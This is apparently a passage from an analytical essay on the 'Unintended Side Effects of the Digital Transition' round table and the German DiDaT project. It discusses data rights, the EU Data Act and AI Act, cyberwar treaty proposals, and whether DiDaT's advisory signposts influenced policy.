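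The experts could choose the subject of the process more freely than its form, because one of the meeting's goals was already to pick unintended side effects for transdisciplinary processes. Roland Scholz and Gerald Steiner had written in 2015 about experience from more than forty such processes. The recommendation is therefore fairly good evidence that the experts thought data an important subject, but weak evidence that they preferred this method to, say, a parliamentary inquiry or a new law.

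### Proposals from individual experts

Eric Bartelsman proposed recalibrating patent rights and reforming copyright in response to the dispute over who creates value from data. The European Union has mostly taken a different route. Its Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives people and companies a right to the data that their connected machines produce, without making anyone the owner. The Act also narrows a property right by preventing manufacturers from using the EU's special protection for databases to keep such data to themselves.

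A factory can therefore demand the vibration records of its milling machine and pass them to a rival maintenance company. But it has no claim on the software trained on those records, so it still has to bargain with the manufacturer over the value of that software.

Peter Parycek and Gabriela Viale Pereira proposed "resilient governance", a global and forward-looking management of risks. They were concerned that nobody anticipates the ethical, environmental, privacy and equality effects of networked technology. In their table entry they name no institution that would do this, so it is an aim more than a policy. Dirk Helbing and Stefan Klauser made a more inventive proposal, "Finance 4.0", which would measure side effects such as pollution and let people trade them, with several kinds of reward besides money, to encourage the reuse of materials.

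Claude Kirchner and Gilles Dowek, the panel's experts on ethics, wrote that machines need a "formal ethics" if they are to follow human ethics, presumably meaning one precise enough for a computer to apply. A rule against putting people in needless danger is easy to accept but hard to formalise, because a programmer would have to define "needless" for every situation the machine might meet. Kirchner and Dowek also listed diverging cultural views on digital machines as a side effect, which raises the question of whose ethics to formalise.

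The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024 and taking effect in stages, avoids much of the difficulty of translating morality into code because it places duties on companies and people. It bans some uses of AI and requires the providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible.

### Cyberwar and autonomous weapons

Richard Hill's proposals on warfare started from the vulnerability of water and electricity supplies, airline control and health services to digital attack, and from the low cost of the weapons. Hill's answer was a Geneva Digital Convention, which has three parts in *Unintended Side Effects of the Digital Transition*:

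- clauses for a binding treaty;
- an agreement between high-tech companies;
- an organisation that would try to determine who launched a cyberattack.

The plan closely follows one from Microsoft. Digital Watch's *Microsoft publishes new documents that continue to shape proposed convention* describes three Microsoft documents, one for each part. Microsoft wanted governments to commit not to launch cyberattacks on the private sector or critical infrastructure, and to stop hacking to steal intellectual property.

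The attribution body addresses a weakness of any such treaty, because nobody can enforce a ban against an unknown attacker. Investigators may trace an attack on a hospital's computers to a server in one country that someone in another country had hijacked. A government can dismiss a rival's accusation as politics, but it would find it harder to dismiss a finding from a body that both sides had accepted.

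When experts discussed Microsoft's plan at the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, the treaty was the least popular part. According to the Internet Governance Project, the audience was very receptive to the company agreement and the attribution body. Heli Tiirmaa-Klaar, an EU official, objected that authoritarian governments wanted new treaties to legalise more control over cyberspace. Tiirmaa-Klaar thought the existing law of armed conflict could meet Microsoft's concerns, and predicted that UN negotiations would end without agreement after 20 years.

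In April 2018, two months before the round-table paper appeared, Microsoft and more than thirty other companies signed the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, pledging not to help governments attack innocent civilians and businesses. States have moved more slowly. UN members endorsed voluntary norms in 2015, including one against damaging other countries' critical infrastructure. The UN General Assembly adopted a convention on cybercrime in December 2024, but it deals with criminals and electronic evidence and doesn't ban attacks by states. Governments still mostly attribute attacks themselves.

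In *A New Convention for Data and Cyberspace*, Hill later argued for a broader treaty that would extend established offline law to the online world. Many countries were already negotiating such rules in trade talks, but Hill considered those the wrong place because they are secretive and open to corporate lobbying.

Hill's other concern was "AI warbots". Armies want autonomous weapons so that they lose fewer soldiers, but Hill warned of "unfriendly fire" and of unclear control and responsibility. An attribution body for cyberattacks wouldn't help much with these weapons, because people may know which army launched a drone that killed a family and still not know whether to blame the commander, the programmer or the manufacturer.

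The AI Act doesn't resolve this either, because it exempts systems used only for military purposes. The general law of armed conflict applies to autonomous weapons as it does to other weapons. Governments have discussed more specific rules at the UN in Geneva for over a decade, but as of late 2026 they have not agreed on a binding treaty.

### How DiDaT turned side effects into advice

The joint proposal on data had the most direct successor, the DiDaT project. DiDaT (2020) described its aim as increasing the "adaptive capacity" of sensitive groups and systems in Germany, meaning their ability to cope with the unintended side effects of digital data. The project presented its results in a white book in March 2021.

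Scholz, Beckedahl and colleagues (2021) state the Bonn message much more strongly in *DiDaT Weißbuch* than the 2018 paper did. They argue, while acknowledging that they are simplifying, that Germany and Europe are losing their leading role in the world because they have not understood how the ownership, economic value, access and use of data are connected. A day of discussion could support the original recommendation, but it is hardly enough to support a diagnosis of Europe's decline.

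The Federal Ministry of Education and Research, a private foundation, the railway company Deutsche Bahn and several other organisations funded DiDaT. Scholz and Ortwin Renn, who represented science, shared the leadership with Markus Beckedahl of the digital-rights website Netzpolitik.org and the technology entrepreneur Stephan Noller, who represented practice. About 75 scientists and 75 practitioners took part, most of them unpaid.

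The process went roughly as follows:

1. **Choose the areas.** The organisers picked seven "vulnerability spaces": mobility, health, small and medium-sized companies, agriculture, social media, trustworthy information, and cybercrime.
2. **Form mixed groups.** Each area had a working group with a facilitator, who was supposed to stay neutral. The aim was equal numbers from science and practice.
3. **Explain the harm.** The groups described side effects and their causes, using both research and practical experience. They examined 24 side effects in separate papers.
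4. **Set out the conflicts.** They recorded what different parties wanted and where those aims clashed.
5. **Write the orientations.** The groups drafted advice on how to respond.
6. **Review the drafts.** Scientists, practitioners and sustainability representatives sent 199 responses, between six and seven per text. Staff of the federal data protection commissioner also checked each chapter against existing law.

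The pandemic made this harder because the groups could not hold large in-person meetings after June 2020. Five of the seven areas received chapters in the white book, and the organisers planned a separate volume for trustworthy information and cybercrime.

An orientation counts as socially robust if it meets five criteria. It must combine practical experience with scientific knowledge, agree with current science, and be understandable enough to have a chance of wide acceptance among those affected. It must also state the limits of the knowledge behind it and who produced it, how, and under what constraints.

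The last two tests require more honesty than is usual in policy advice. But the third requires only the potential to win acceptance, and none of the five measures whether the advice works, so a group could pass them all with a recommendation that changes nothing. The organisers recognised the problem with acceptance. Each group had only about six practitioners, so they doubted that every interest was represented and planned a further consultation after publication.

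### The combine harvester

The group on agriculture found that it is often unclear who may use farm data, such as the data a modern combine harvester records as it crosses a field, and who may keep others from using it. A farmer could become dependent on companies that know a lot about the farm's harvest.

This is because several parties help to create the data or have an interest in them. Scholz, Beckedahl and colleagues (2021) explain in *DiDaT-Roadmap* that the manufacturer collects the data on the farmer's land and wants to know how the machine performs. Companies that sold the farmer seed and other supplies are also interested in the data. The public has an interest too, because combined data from many farms could help to predict market prices and supply.

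Sharing farm data would make them more useful to the public, but harvest data reveal a farmer's income, and a farmer is a private person as well as a business. According to DiDaT's *Wege zu einem verantwortungsvollen Umgang mit digitalen Daten* (2021), only some of those involved welcomed "data commons", shared pools of data for public and private use.

The roadmap therefore calls for rules on allocating the use of valuable data that several parties help to create. This is sensible, but it doesn't settle the hard questions of whether the seed company must pay, whether the farmer can refuse, or what happens when the farmer sells the machine. Elsewhere, the roadmap comes closer to an answer by mentioning legal scholar Karl-Heinz Fezer's proposal for a European data agency that could regulate who uses which data.

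The Data Act now settles part of the matter. A farmer who owns or leases a connected harvester can obtain its data and have the manufacturer pass them to an adviser or seed company. The manufacturer needs a contract with the farmer to use non-personal data. But the Act gives these rights to the machine's user, and many farmers hire a contractor to bring in the harvest. In that case the contractor is probably the user, even though the data describe the farmer's field. DiDaT's question about allocation remains open for those farms.

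### The ten signposts

The roadmap draws on the orientations in the five chapters and on the project's general findings. It has ten "signposts":

| Signpost | Main advice |
|---|---|
| 1. Law enforcement | Develop a plan to stop illegal collection of personal data, such as hidden tracking without consent |
| 2. Data law | Clarify ownership, possession and rights of use, which are scattered across many laws |
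| 3. Data sovereignty | Set rules for sharing the use of data that several parties helped to create |
| 4. Advisory boards | Create bodies in which the state, civil society, science and business meet the largest technology companies |
| 5. Clearing house | Set up a trusted forum, perhaps a foundation, to explain fakes and help their victims |
| 6. Public goods | Consider a coordinating office for digital transport infrastructure |
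| 7. Quality control | Assess digital health applications openly and independently |
| 8. Data classification | Help people and small companies sort data by the protection they need, and establish data commons |
| 9. Digital literacy | Teach people how digital systems work, who pays for them and where to get help |
| 10. Trade-offs | Build a framework for business data and face conflicts such as encryption against crime prevention |

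The first signpost responds to what DiDaT calls a "legal dilemma". People can hardly use the internet without giving companies personal data to exploit, but German law recognises a right to decide about one's own data. DiDaT's organisers concluded that adequate protection isn't possible under current tracking practices. They recommended a discussion in a neutral forum as a possible first step. Some of the practices they listed may already have been illegal, and a regulator with enough staff would probably have achieved more against those.

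Many of the other signposts are also proposals for a new body, forum or discussion. The clearing house and the assessment of health applications are the easiest to check, because someone can find out whether they exist and whether people trust them. Scholz and colleagues acknowledge that the signposts aren't enough and that the route also needs strong "guardrails", which civil society, business and public authorities would have to build.

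### Weighing risks against benefits

While DiDaT was finishing, Renn worked on a broader approach with two IASS colleagues, Grischa Beier and Pia-Johanna Schweizer. Their 2021 paper, *The opportunities and risks of digitalisation for sustainable development*, argues for a "systemic risk-benefit perspective" that considers ecological, economic and social effects together. This approach drops the round table's awkward question of whether anyone intended a side effect. It also brings the benefits back into the assessment, since many of them are closely tied to the risks.

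Anonymity on social media is their clearest example. It lets people speak without fear of reprisals but also encourages insults and threats, according to the Research Institute for Sustainability's *Digitalisation creates opportunities and risks for sustainability* (2020), which describes a paper that the three wrote and Renn presented at the German government's Digital Summit. A regulator who saw the threats on a list of unseens and ended anonymity to remove them would also silence some of the people anonymity protects.

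The Research Institute for Sustainability's *The Opportunities and Risks of Digitalisation for Sustainable Development* (2021) calls for involving developers, users and regulators early, because of path dependencies, in which early choices can become difficult to reverse. For instance, a city might run its buses, tickets and parking through one company's platform and discover the drawbacks only when switching has become too expensive.

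For developers and their companies, this means making products that need less energy and material, and setting clear environmental goals, such as running servers only on renewable electricity. Beier also criticised devices that wear out quickly and are hard to repair. Users need access and digital literacy, and should have a say in how services develop. Governments are mainly responsible for clear rules on data security and sovereignty, fast internet in rural areas, and support for smaller companies. All of these groups should help design the rules.

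This is a better framework for decisions than a list of side effects, but the decisions are still political. A delivery service may save fuel, put shops out of business and give disabled people more independence. Setting these effects side by side doesn't determine how much weight each should get.

### Did DiDaT change anything?

Eight digital-policy specialists from five parties in the Bundestag, the German parliament, formed a group to monitor DiDaT. They asked demanding questions and commented on the interim results. Their involvement shows that some lawmakers paid attention to the project, but not that it changed the law. The best evidence of influence would be a law whose drafters cited the white book, or a manufacturer that rewrote its contracts because of it.

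The Data Act's resemblance to DiDaT's advice is only weak evidence that DiDaT influenced it. The European Commission announced plans for the Act in February 2020, a year before the white book came out. The 2018 paper preceded that announcement, but many others were already arguing for better access to data.

In *Transdisciplinary knowledge integration PART II*, the organisers' own evaluation, Scholz, Köckler and colleagues (2023) examine how the five groups, with 10 to 18 participants each, combined different kinds of knowledge. They conclude that such processes produce better results when participants reflect on which of seven types of integration they are using, from reconciling scientific and practical reasoning to handling social conflict. The evaluation does not address whether anyone acted on the groups' results, and the evaluators had helped to lead or write up the work they were assessing.

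Critics can object that a process like this only advises, so a company that profits from tracking people could agree with the orientations and carry on as before. The organisers reply that binding decisions belong elsewhere. They left politicians out of the working groups to keep daily politics away, and expected later discussions to turn the orientations into decisions, voluntary commitments and regulations. They also argue that people discuss conflicts more openly in a protected setting.

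The reply is fairly convincing for farm machinery, where manufacturers need farmers as customers and both sides gain from clear rules, but much weaker for the companies that hold the most personal data. DiDaT approached Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft at the start. Some representatives agreed to take part, but some of them later withdrew. One reported failing to convince management that taking part would be worthwhile. Some DiDaT participants strongly advised against including these companies, because in similar projects they had delivered their own message instead of discussing anything.

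The organisers left the five out of the white book and planned to talk to them in another forum. Scholz and colleagues justify this by describing the five as supranational economic actors that don't have to negotiate with other groups as equals. That is probably true, but it means the method worked least well where the imbalance of power was greatest.

Binding law doesn't fully solve this problem either. acatech (2026), Germany's national academy of science and engineering, reports that the few dominant technology companies often refuse to comply with EU digital law. Companies that resist a regulator with the power to fine them have little reason to follow an advisory board, so the boards in the fourth signpost would probably need legal powers to make companies attend and answer questions.
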